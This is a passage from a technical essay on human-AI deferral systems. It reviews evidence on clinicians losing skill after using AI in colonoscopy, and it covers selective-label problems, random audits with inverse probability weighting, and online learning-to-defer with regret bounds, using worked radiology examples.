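The first premise does not specify which scans keep a radiologist good at reading the hard ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that people who see only unusual cases will handle them badly, because they lack the awareness that routine work gives. In the invented screening programme of the previous section, the AI removed 70% of the scans but only 5% of the cancers. Radiologists there would lose almost no useful practice if seeing cancers is what maintains their skill, but they would lose most of it if they need thousands of normal scans to recognise what is abnormal.

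### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence about doctors comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI ran only on some days.

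The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

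There are several reasons to doubt that the AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. The endoscopists therefore saw different patients, and they may have worked faster, since total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. At the clinic with the highest initial detection rate, the rate fell 12.1 points from 39.7%, and some of that fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. Even on days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found unaided before. Either they had become worse by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

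*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats a further objection, that the study's secondary measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That 20% fall is close to the 21% fall in the main measure, but it missed statistical significance because the number of adenomas varies more from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but they were so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of almost half.

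If the drop was real, reduced effort is a better explanation than lost skill. Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to find adenomas, and they were still performing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking the screen. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) add that doctors may shift their attention to work the AI does not do, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

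The AI in the Polish study assisted endoscopists, who still examined every patient in full, whereas a deferral system takes whole cases away from doctors. A radiologist in such a system could lose far more practice than the Polish doctors did. But if the system hides its predictions, she has no marks on the screen to rely on. Any claim that deferral erodes skill is therefore an inference from this study, and the effect could be larger or smaller than six points.

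### Two studies that found no decline

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI. At least two other studies have measured much the same thing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

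| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did detectably better or worse after the AI than before it. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% nearly disappears after adjusting for who did the examinations, because the people who were better at detection did most of the examinations in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different things.

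Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested people after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone, which would again suggest that effort is the cause. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using the AI.

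*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, its endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI. Over three years their unaided detection did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better. Alternation alone therefore does not necessarily cause a decline.

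In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura suggests that the endoscopists may have learned from the AI. This is plausible because a mark on the screen gives immediate feedback on a spot the doctor was about to pass over. But three more years of ordinary experience could also explain the improvement. The study covered a single hospital, and according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the research team included developers of the AI.

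### Trainees and minimum reading volumes

Trainees find more adenomas while an AI is helping them. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* lists a Hong Kong trial in which trainees found at least one adenoma in 57.5% of patients with AI and 44.5% without. The higher figure reflects the accuracy of the trainee and the AI together, but a deferral system needs the trainee's accuracy alone, and trials of this kind do not measure what trainees have learned.

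Singh and colleagues summarise two studies outside medicine that did test people without AI afterwards. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code by themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students an AI tutor without safeguards. The students solved more problems while they had it but later scored below classmates who had never used it. In both studies, people learned less because the AI did part of the work that would have taught them, not because they forgot what they already knew.

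The less experienced Norwegians may have had the same problem without anyone noticing. An average of 17 months passed between their first phase and their last, long enough for beginners to improve. Their unaided detection barely changed, but there was no comparison group of trainees without AI, so it is unclear whether they would have improved more without it. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research that estimated trainees need 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach adequate detection. Another study they cite found no further improvement after the first 300.

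Screening programmes can protect skill by requiring each radiologist to read a minimum number of scans, but deferral changes what such a number means. Suppose 50,000 women attend a year, one radiologist reads each scan, and the minimum is 5,000 scans each. Ten radiologists can meet it. If an AI clears 70% of the scans, with cancers distributed as in the invented programme, 15,000 are left:

| Arrangement | Scans per radiologist | Cancers per radiologist |
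|---|---|---|
| Ten radiologists, no AI | 5,000 | 30 |
| Ten radiologists, with AI | 1,500 | 28 or 29 |
| Three radiologists, with AI | 5,000 | 95 |

If the programme keeps all ten radiologists, each reads far fewer cases than the minimum but sees almost as many cancers as before. If it keeps three, each meets the minimum and sees three times as many cancers, but the programme has little cover when someone leaves. A minimum number of cancers, rather than cases, would favour keeping all ten. Which minimum is better depends on whether people learn more from the positive cases or from the many normal ones, which Bainbridge's first premise leaves open.

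### How a correct rule can use up a skill

Suppose a radiologist in another invented department is right on 80% of hard scans and the AI on 75%. To save her time, the department sends her only 30% of them. Each month, her accuracy on hard scans moves one-fifth of the way towards

0.60 + 0.30 × (share of the hard scans she reads)

At a share of 30%, this target is 0.69. Her accuracy falls to 77.8% after one month and 76.0% after two, and in the third month it drops below the AI's. The rule "defer when q(x) ≥ c(x)" then stops sending her hard scans, so the target falls to 0.60.

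| Months | 30% of hard scans, then none | Half of them | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| 6 | 67.5% | 76.3% | 87.4% |
| 12 | 62.0% | 75.3% | 89.3% |

After a year, the AI reads every hard scan and gets 75% right. If the radiologist had read them all instead, she would by then be right on 89%, with her accuracy still rising toward 90%. Yet the decision to stop deferring to her was correct given her accuracy at the time.

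The radiologist has to read more than half of the hard scans to stay ahead of this AI. Against an AI that is 85% accurate, she would need to read five-sixths of them, and against one above 90%, no amount of practice would be enough. Similarly, Huang and Vishnoi prove that in their model, a better AI widens the range of starting points from which a person ends up with no skill.

The speed of the decline affects only when she falls behind the AI. If her accuracy moved one-twentieth of the way to its target each month, she would fall behind in the twelfth month instead of the third. How much she benefits from the first few scans matters much more. If the target were 0.60 + 0.30 × √share, so that a little practice helped a lot, reading 30% of the hard scans would keep her accuracy at about 76% and the rule would never stop deferring to her. The model also uses the share of scans she reads rather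 than the number, although 30% of a large hospital's hard scans may be more than a small hospital receives in total.

Another assumption is that she learns nothing from easy scans or from the AI. In a version of Huang and Vishnoi's model where people also learn by studying the AI's output, those who delegated everything kept some skill, but less than the AI's. When they learned from the AI as strongly as they forgot, they ended halfway between no skill and the AI's level.

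The colonoscopy studies give little reason to expect a fall from 80% to 62% within a year, but those doctors kept examining patients throughout. None of the three studies shows what happens to the skills of someone who stops seeing a kind of case altogether.

Methods that track an expert over time do not solve this problem. Mou and colleagues tested theirs on abusive tweets with a simulated moderator who improves over a sequence of ten tweets. Their recurrent version was right on 93.9% of tweets, compared with 93.0% for a single rule. But this moderator improves with each position in the sequence even if the AI handles every tweet. A system trained on such a simulation can learn to track improvement, but the training does not reward it for sending someone a case for practice.

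### Reserving cases for practice

A trainee who is right on 65% of hard scans would get none of them under the usual rule, because the AI is right on 75%. In the model, her accuracy would then drift down to 60%. If the department instead sent her all the hard scans, say 100 a month, it would get 16 fewer right over the first three months than with the AI. After that she would be more accurate than the AI, and by the seventh month the department would have made up the loss. Eventually it would get almost 15 more scans right every month than with the AI.

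If she left after six months, though, the department would still be about two correct answers short, and her next employer would benefit from her skill. In Singh and colleagues' economic model, a firm whose workers cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to gain. When workers can move, firms may instead favour people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because the chance to build valuable skills attracts them. Trainees could then get the least practice.

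Reserving a small share of live cases for people does less good in this model. Suppose the department keeps sending the experienced radiologist 30% of the hard scans after she has fallen behind the AI. Her accuracy settles at 69%, so with 100 hard scans a month the department gets about two fewer right than if the AI read them all. But if the AI failed and she had to read everything, she would get nine more right per 100 than she would without this practice. If backup is the only benefit, the practice is worthwhile only when the AI is unavailable more than a sixth of the time. Having her read all the hard scans for a few months would put her back ahead of the AI, though at first the department would get fewer right than with the 30% share.

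The trainee can practice on old scans whose answers are known without her mistakes harming patients. If these scans taught her as much as live ones, reading 100 a month would make her better than the AI in the third month. A radiologist who is still better than the AI would spend the same time better on live scans, because she gets practice and the patients get a more accurate reading. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends giving junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability, which a department could do by choosing old scans slightly harder than those a trainee already gets right.

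Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that clinicians regularly work or train in simulation with the AI switched off. This may not be enough on its own. In the Polish study, endoscopists worked without AI in almost half of their examinations after it was introduced, and detection fell in those examinations. If they were paying less attention, more sessions without AI might not have helped. Singh and colleagues list another option, making people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's.

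Practice on old scans also shows the department how accurate each person is, even on the kinds of scan that the rule no longer sends them.

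## Missing labels when the AI decides cases alone

Outside practice sessions, a deployed system learns how accurate a radiologist is only from the cases it passes to her. To estimate q(x), engineers need her answer m and the correct answer y on the same case. To estimate c(x) they need only y, since they can always look up what the AI predicted. Everyday records can lack y or m for three reasons:

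| What is missing | Example | Can engineers estimate c(x)? | Can they estimate q(x)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome, because a decision prevented it | A bank declines a purchase, so nobody learns whether it was fraudulent | No | No |
| The outcome, for now | A cancer missed at screening causes symptoms a year later | Only from older cases | Only from older cases |
| The person's answer, because the AI decided the case | The AI clears a scan and no radiologist reads it | Yes, once the outcome is known | No |

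Late outcomes eventually arrive, although they then describe the radiologist as she was a year ago, but waiting cannot supply her answers for scans she never read. If the AI decides 10,000 more scans alone and all their outcomes become known, the estimate of c(x) becomes more precise while the estimate of q(x) does not change.

Leitão and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot update an ordinary deferral system with the records it produces, because the cases the AI kept have no human answer. The problem is worse if a database records a missing answer as a wrong one, because the surrogate loss from the first section then treats every case the AI kept as a mistake by the radiologist. If she reads half of the scans of some kind and gets 92% of those right, the network would learn a q(x) of 46%.

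### Outcomes that a decision hides

A judge finds out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing the defendant on bail. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A model trained on the known outcomes estimates how often released defendants fail to return, which can be very different from how often all defendants would fail to return if they were all released.

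Suppose judges release half of the defendants with a certain record, choosing those whose families came to the hearing, and the files do not mention families. If 10% of the released defendants fail to return and 40% of the others would have, the true rate for the whole group is 25%, but a model trained on the released defendants learns 10%. A test on released defendants would also give 10%, so it would not reveal the error. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded information distorts both a model's predictions and its evaluation.

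Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made the same kind of comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of pretrial release. Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 700, and 70 of them fail to return. Because the analyst knows the outcomes of all 900 people the lenient judge released, she can let an algorithm "detain" the 200 it rates riskiest and count the failures among the remaining 700. If there are 50, the lenient judge and the algorithm together did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The rates have to match because anyone can reduce the number of failures by releasing fewer people.

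The comparison assumes that both judges see similar defendants, as they would if the court assigned cases at random. It also provides little information about the 100 people the lenient judge detained. An algorithm working alone might have released some of them, and there is no record of what they would have done if released. The result is a good guide to the algorithm's own performance only if it would have detained most of those 100 too. The method can test only policies stricter than the most lenient judge's.

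The same logic applies to human answers in a deferral system. A department that used to send 60% of its scans to radiologists can use those records to test a rule that would send 40%, provided the 40% all fall within the 60%. After switching to 40%, it cannot use the new records to test a return to 60%, because they lack radiologists' answers for the other scans. The records from before the AI began deciding more cases alone are therefore worth keeping, although the radiologists' accuracy may have changed since then.

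### Treating experts' agreement as the answer

Statisticians often correct for selection by giving extra weight to observed cases that resemble the unobserved ones. This requires every kind of case to have some chance of being observed, a condition called positivity. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that experts often violate this condition. If every judge detains everyone charged with murder, no weighting can recover how those defendants would have behaved if released.

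Their solution is to take the experts' word for it when they are nearly unanimous. With D = 1 for the decision that reveals the outcome, it works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which gives P(D = 1 | x) for every case.
2. If P(D = 1 | x) is below a small threshold (5% in their experiments), add the case to the training data with the experts' decision as its label.
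3. Give each case with a known outcome a weight of 1 / P(D = 1 | x).

The researchers tried adding labels to data from 83,311 referrals to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county investigates only some of the calls, and it learns whether the child had to be placed outside the home only for those. Adding labels did not improve measured accuracy, probably because the model was rarely confident that workers would screen a call out. When the researchers then replaced some of the labels with artificial ones, a model trained only on known outcomes did badly on calls that workers had confidently and correctly screened out. Testing the model only on calls with known outcomes did not reveal this failure.

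Using experts' consistent decisions as labels is risky because experts can agree and be wrong. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, simulated 20 experts who chose which emergency patients needed priority. A model trained only on who was later hospitalised had an AUROC of 0.795. When half of the experts wrongly turned down all women, adding the experts' consistent decisions still raised the AUROC to 0.816, because the method filtered out a bias that the other half did not share. When all 20 turned down all women, the AUROC fell to 0.602. Records of decisions don't show whether experts agree because of knowledge or prejudice. The researchers suggest checking whether the added labels greatly change how often the model selects each group. A large change is a warning of shared bias, but not proof.

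The method can supply labels for training the classifier, but those labels cannot be used to measure the accuracy of the people who supplied them. If a department treats its radiologists' unanimous answers as correct, their accuracy on those scans is 100% by definition, and the deferral rule will send them every such scan.

### A recovery that nobody sees

When the AI takes over cases because a person's accuracy has fallen, it removes the evidence that would show the person improving. Suppose a radiologist is normally right on 92% of medium scans and the AI on 85%. She reads about 50 of these scans a month, and engineers refit the rule each month to her latest answers.

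1. In March she is ill and gets only 80% of them right.
2. At the end of the month, her estimate is below the AI's 85%, so the new rule stops sending her medium scans. Given her accuracy in March, this is correct.
3. In April she is back at 92%, but she reads no medium scans.
4. The engineers find no new answers from her and keep the figure of 80%. The outcomes of the scans the AI read confirm that its own accuracy is 85%.

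Every later refit repeats step 4. The department gets seven fewer medium scans right in every 100 for as long as it keeps this procedure.

The radiologist can stop receiving scans even if she is never ill. If her accuracy stays at 92%, she still has about a 4% chance of making eight or more errors in 50 scans, which would put her measured accuracy below the AI's. Over 12 monthly refits, the chance that this happens through bad luck alone is about 42%. If the rule overestimates her accuracy, it sends her more scans, and her answers correct the estimate. Only underestimates last, so a department that refits this way will gradually come to use its radiologists too little.

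Mou and colleagues simulated sudden five-step lapses, which did no lasting damage. In the five steps after a lapse, the system's advantage over a single fixed rule was back to its usual size for all three annotators. But nobody retrained the system during the test, so it kept its learned accuracy curve, and a few bad answers could not permanently lower its estimate. To detect recoveries, the researchers suggest occasionally deferring solely to collect feedback.

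### Retraining on answers that the AI has influenced

Hospitals often have no independent record of the correct diagnosis, so they train models on what their doctors decided. If the doctors saw the previous model's suggestion, each new model partly learns from the old one. Unlike in the loop above, every case here has a human label, but the label may be wrong without anyone being able to tell.

Sühr and colleagues describe this process with a function g(u), where u is the quality of the current model and g(u) is the quality of people's answers when they see its suggestions. If the next model imitates those answers perfectly, its quality will be g(u). Models therefore improve each round while g(u) is above u, get worse while it is below, and settle where the two are equal. A company that measures only how well its model matches its staff cannot tell whether quality has settled at a high or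 low level, because the match is close in either case.

In their knapsack experiment, people submitted solutions worth 89.4% of the maximum when they saw suggestions worth about 72%, and 92.6% when they saw suggestions worth 92%. The second gain over the suggestions was too small to distinguish from zero, so the researchers expect the loop to settle at that level. People who saw no suggestions reached 90.9%, so on this task many rounds of retraining would end only slightly above unaided human work. The researchers did not run the loop. They trained their models on optimal solutions, and models that had learned from people's mistakes might have influenced people differently.

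Later tests have run such loops, but with simulated people. In *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025), a digit classifier fell from 90% accuracy to 57% over ten rounds as the simulated feedback deteriorated with it. A version that corrected errors by looking up data of known origin ended at 94.6%. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) had simulated people repeat an AI's reports without adding evidence, and more of them did so when the AI was confident. Training the models to discount repeated reports reduced three measures of the resulting error by 65% to 91%. Both results suggest recording where each label came from, but they don't show how often real doctors merely repeat the AI's answers.

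*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) studies a more extreme loop, in which each generation of a medical text model learns only from reports written by the previous one. A hospital whose doctors still make their own decisions is in a better position because their answers add some new information.

Collecting more answers helps with an unseen recovery, but it helps here only if people answer before they see the AI's answer. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes such a procedure for checking chatbot conversations. An AI and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, another reviewer sees both labels and the AI's reasoning before making the final decision.

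### Sending a random share to people

A department can prevent the unseen recovery by sending people a small random share of the cases that the AI would otherwise decide alone. Let e(x) be the probability that a person reviews case x. It is 1 for cases the rule defers and, say, 0.05 for cases the AI keeps. Let R be 1 if a person reviewed the case and 0 if not. An estimate of the person's accuracy over all n cases is then

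q̂ = (1/n) · Σ R · 1{m = y} / e(x)

Inverse probability weighting counts each reviewed case 1/e(x) times, where e(x) is the probability that the case is reviewed. Suppose a department has 1,000 scans. The radiologist reads the 400 that the rule defers and gets 312 right. She also reads a random 30 of the other 600 and gets 29 right. Her raw accuracy is 341 out of 430, or 79%. Each deferred scan counts once and each randomly chosen scan counts 20 times, so the weighted estimate is (312 + 29 × 20) / 1,000, or 89%. This is roughly how accurate she would be if she read all 1,000 scans.

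Engineers need the weights when they average over cases with different chances of review. For a single kind of scan that the AI always keeps, the plain average of the audited answers is enough. Both estimates are unbiased because software drew the cases at random. If a manager picked them instead, the choice might depend on something missing from the records, as with the families at the bail hearing.

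Large weights make the estimate unstable. One more error among the 30 audited scans would lower it from 89% to 87%. If no scans are audited, weighting cannot correct the estimate. Lykouris and Weng's separate queue for informative posts also collects labels that would otherwise be missing, but it selects the types of post the system is still unsure about.

An audit measures the right thing only if someone establishes the correct answer, through follow-up or a second reader, and the audited case looks like any other deferred case. People may judge a case differently if they know it is a test. Hiding the AI's prediction keeps the radiologist's answer independent, but if the system normally shows its prediction, the audit measures q(x) when the deferral rule needs q(x, s). The department can let the AI's answer stand and only record the radiologist's, so the audit need not put patients at risk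 and takes only her time.

### How long a small clinic has to wait

Suppose that a radiologist has long been right on 95% of the scans that the AI now keeps, and the clinic wants to know if she has fallen to 90%. The standard formula for the number of reviewed cases is

n = [ (1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Here p₀ is 0.95 and p₁ is 0.90. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The result is about 185 cases. A clinic that sees 200 cases a week and lets the AI decide 70% of them has 140 to draw from:

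| Share reviewed | Reviews per week | Weeks to reach 185 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8 | 66 |
| 5% | 7 | 26 |
| 10% | 14 | 13 |
| 20% | 28 | 7 |

At 5%, the clinic needs half a year, and it would still miss one such fall in five. A decline that lasted a month would be over long before the test finished. If four radiologists shared the audits, the clinic would need two years to test each of them. A hospital with 20 times as many cases would need nine days to test one person.

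The figure of 185 also assumes that the clinic knows her earlier accuracy was exactly 95%. If it has to estimate that too, it needs about 435 cases from each period. Detecting a smaller fall, to 93% instead of 90%, takes about 1,030 cases even when her earlier accuracy is known.

The recovery in the earlier example is easier to detect because the change is larger. Distinguishing 92% from 80% takes about 72 medium scans. But with 50 medium scans a month and a 10% share, the clinic would need more than 14 months to collect them, and in that time the AI would make about 50 more errors than the radiologist would have.

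Random audits, like random warm-up sets, are almost useless for measuring missed cancers. In the invented screening programme, a 5% audit would probably include none of the three cancers that the AI cleared. The programme would instead have to insert known cancers into the radiologist's list, as Evans and colleagues did, even though this raises the base rate slightly.

### When nobody kept a random share

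Many departments have only the records their old rule left behind. Without further assumptions, those records give a range. If people reviewed a share s of some kind of case and were right on a share a of those, then

s · a ≤ q ≤ s · a + (1 − s)

The lower limit on a person's accuracy assumes they would have been wrong on every case the AI decided alone, and the upper limit assumes they would have been right on all of them. If a radiologist read 20 of 100 similar scans and got 18 right, her accuracy on all 100 is between 18% and 98%. That range is too wide to help in choosing a deferral rule.

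Assuming a limit on how selective the old process was narrows the range. On average, the scans in this example had odds of one to four of reaching her. Suppose the odds for scans she would get wrong were between half and twice as high. Those scans then had between a one in nine and a one in three chance of review, so the two errors on record imply between 6 and 18 errors in all 100 scans, and her accuracy is between 82% and 94%. The department should defer these scans to her if the AI is right on 80% of them, but if the AI is right on 85%, the records are not enough to decide.

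Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use limits of this kind to choose a policy. They compare each policy with a baseline, such as current practice, under the least favourable weights within the limits, and pick the policy that does best in that comparison. The method therefore changes current practice only where the evidence for a change is strong. The records cannot show whether "twice as high" is the right limit, so somebody who knows how the department used to select cases has to judge it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only ranges when decision-makers saw more than the records contain. To get a single figure, it has to assume that selection depended only on recorded information and that every kind of case had a real chance of being observed.

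Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, make those assumptions in order to train a deferral rule from partial records. Each record contains a case, the action a person took and the reward r that followed, such as the profit on a loan at the interest rate the person offered. Nobody knows what another rate would have earned. Let d(x) be the probability of giving the case to a person, C the cost of that person's time, π₀(a | x) the probability that people chose action a in the past, and π(a | x) the probability that the AI would choose it. Training maximises the sum over all records of

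d(x) · (r − C) + (1 − d(x)) · r · π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

The first part estimates the person's value from the recorded rewards. The second estimates the AI's value by reweighting the records in which the person did what the AI would do. If people offered a low rate to a quarter of similar applicants and the AI would offer it to all of them, each record of a low-rate offer counts four times. Using rewards instead of labels avoids some of the selective labels problem. Leitão and colleagues note that a declined purchase earns nothing whether or not it was fraudulent, so its reward is known even though its label is not.

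Gao and colleagues tested the method on about 300 passages from biomedical papers that five crowdworkers had labelled. A correct decision earned one point.

| Cost of a human decision | People alone | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 |
| 0.10 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 |
| 0.30 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

The combination scored about the same as the better party or higher. But its score rose when the cost went from 0.05 to 0.10, and a higher cost cannot raise the best achievable score. Differences of two points are therefore probably noise, and only the gain at a cost of 0.10 is clearly larger.

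When people always take the same action in a certain kind of case, the weights no longer work. Gao and colleagues then assume, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues do, that the action people never chose was worse. They prove that the resulting bias is no larger than the loss from people's consistent mistakes.

Leitão and colleagues point out that the method still needs a human decision in every record. This suits a department that is about to introduce deferral. In a department whose rule has been running for a year, people never decided the cases that the AI kept, so the records of those cases contain no human reward to learn from.

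*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) drops the assumption that the files contain everything the decision-makers knew. Its method trains the deferral rule against a range of possible past selection probabilities, much as Kallus and Zhou do for policies without deferral. Deferral helps here because the person who receives a case can still see information missing from the files, such as the family in the courtroom. That benefit depends on whether the new decision-makers notice the same things as the people who made the recorded decisions.

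## Updating the deferral rule during use

The methods in the previous section learn from records that engineers already have. A deferral system can also update its rule after each case, as soon as feedback on its decision is available. This feedback usually covers only the option the system chose. If it sent a scan to the radiologist on duty, the feedback shows whether she was right, but not whether her colleague would have been. Machine-learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine, because a gambler who plays one machine never sees what the others would have paid.

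With such feedback, a system that always picks whoever looks best can stay wrong about everyone else. Most bandit methods therefore explore, which means they sometimes pick a party that does not look best to learn how good it is. Random audits have the same purpose, but the AI's answer can still be used during an audit, whereas in bandit learning the patient gets the answer of whichever party the system tried.

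This framework does not suit every deferral problem. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) argues that a single reward per choice cannot easily reflect both the cost of asking an expert and the value of the answer for later training.

### Two kinds of regret

Researchers judge these systems by their regret, the total extra loss compared with a stated reference rule. Regret depends heavily on which reference is used. Suppose a department has 1,000 medium scans. The AI is right on 85% of the scans in each half, while the radiologist is right on 92% of the first 500 and 78% of the last 500.

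| Rule | First 500 | Last 500 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the radiologist | 460 | 390 | 850 |
| Always the AI | 425 | 425 | 850 |
| Switch to the AI halfway | 460 | 425 | 885 |

A system that gets 850 cases right has no regret against the best fixed choice, but a regret of 35 against a rule that may change. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) measures regret the second way, comparing each choice with the best option at that moment.

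A reference can also be too strong to be useful. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) consider a reference that can pick a new rule for every case after seeing all the answers. If the answers are random and the experts are wrong, every real system falls behind this reference by the same amount per case, however long it runs. Dang and colleagues therefore measure regret against the best single rule in hindsight.

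### Learning whom to ask when the staff keep changing

Their method handles one case at a time:

1. A case arrives, together with a list of the experts who are available.
2. The system scores every possible answer and every available expert. Each score is a weighted sum of the features in x.
3. It usually takes the option with the highest score. With a small probability, it picks one of the options at random instead.
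4. It learns whether its choice was right and, if it asked an expert, what that cost.
5. If the choice was right, it raises that option's score for similar cases and lowers the scores of the other available options. The update is larger for options that had little chance of selection, as in the inverse probability weighting of the previous section.

In the paper's usual setting, a wrong choice leaves the scores unchanged. While an expert is away, her scores do not drop relative to those of the experts who are present, so she returns with roughly the scores she had when she left.

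The chance of a random pick starts at one half and falls to 10% by the thousandth case and 1% by the millionth. The software can pick an answer at random as well as a person to defer to. With three possible diagnoses and two radiologists on duty, about 6% of patients around the thousandth case would get a randomly chosen diagnosis. The method needs to try answers at random because it is told only whether its own choice was right, never the correct answer. A hospital that learns the diagnosis later can check every possible answer against it, and would only need random picks to test its radiologists.

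Dang and colleagues prove that expected regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. Ignoring constants, the bound is 100 extra errors in the first 1,000 cases and 10,000 in the first million, or an average of 0.1 and 0.01 per case. But with three answers and two experts, the constants multiply these figures by more than 50 at the setting the paper suggests. The bound after 1,000 cases is then more than one extra error per case, so it excludes no possible result. The version in the conference proceedings, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026), gave a multiplier of only five for the same example.

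A second bound grows with √T, so it averages about 0.03 per case after 1,000 cases and 0.001 after a million. It requires one option to have nearly all of the total score (at least three quarters) on every case. An answer's score is its chance of being correct, and an expert's is one minus their expected cost. The answers' scores add up to 1 and an expert's score is at most 1, so no expert can have more than half of the total. The condition can therefore hold only if the AI should keep every case. The paper calls the condition a theoretical regime and does not assume it in the experiments.

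In the hardest experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four subjects with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert at first classified two subjects perfectly and guessed on the others, then gradually moved to a different pair. Each was initially available 70% of the time, and this share then drifted at random. Accuracy rose over the run, and each expert mostly received articles they could classify. However, the paper does not compare the method with a rule that ignores drift, so the experiment cannot show how much the updating helped.

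Another test used real people's labels for noisy photographs. The researchers had corrupted the labels so that each of three experts was reliable on only four of the ten categories. Nothing changed over the course of the test. The system was right on 65.2% of the photographs, compared with 61.5% for a rule that asked a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below one half. The system deferred on about 95% of the photographs, and the rule on about 55%.

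### What a fixed reference says about drift

The T^(2/3) guarantee holds however the experts' accuracy changes, as long as the changes do not depend on what the system does. It covers the effects of a radiologist's illness, but not fatigue from the cases the system sends her or lost skill because it sends her none.

Even for outside changes, the guarantee covers less than it seems to, because its reference is one fixed scoring formula. Drift can affect that formula's choices only through x, which may include the date or the hour. If x includes the date, the formula can lower a radiologist's score slightly every day and send her scans to the AI once she falls behind. But a weighted sum of the date and other features cannot track her decline and later recovery unless x also includes something like a record of sick leave.

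If x contains no sign of the change, the best fixed rule in the example above gets 850 scans right. A system that does equally well has no regret, even though it makes 35 avoidable errors in every such cycle. The theorem does not guarantee even this performance, because it assumes that one fixed formula does as well on the training loss as the best formula for each case separately, which is false when accuracy changes in a way that x does not show.

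Late changes are also harder to notice than early ones. By the millionth case, about one in every 500 cases is randomly assigned to a radiologist who is one of five options, and each result changes the scores less than it would have at the start.

### Tracking a hidden state

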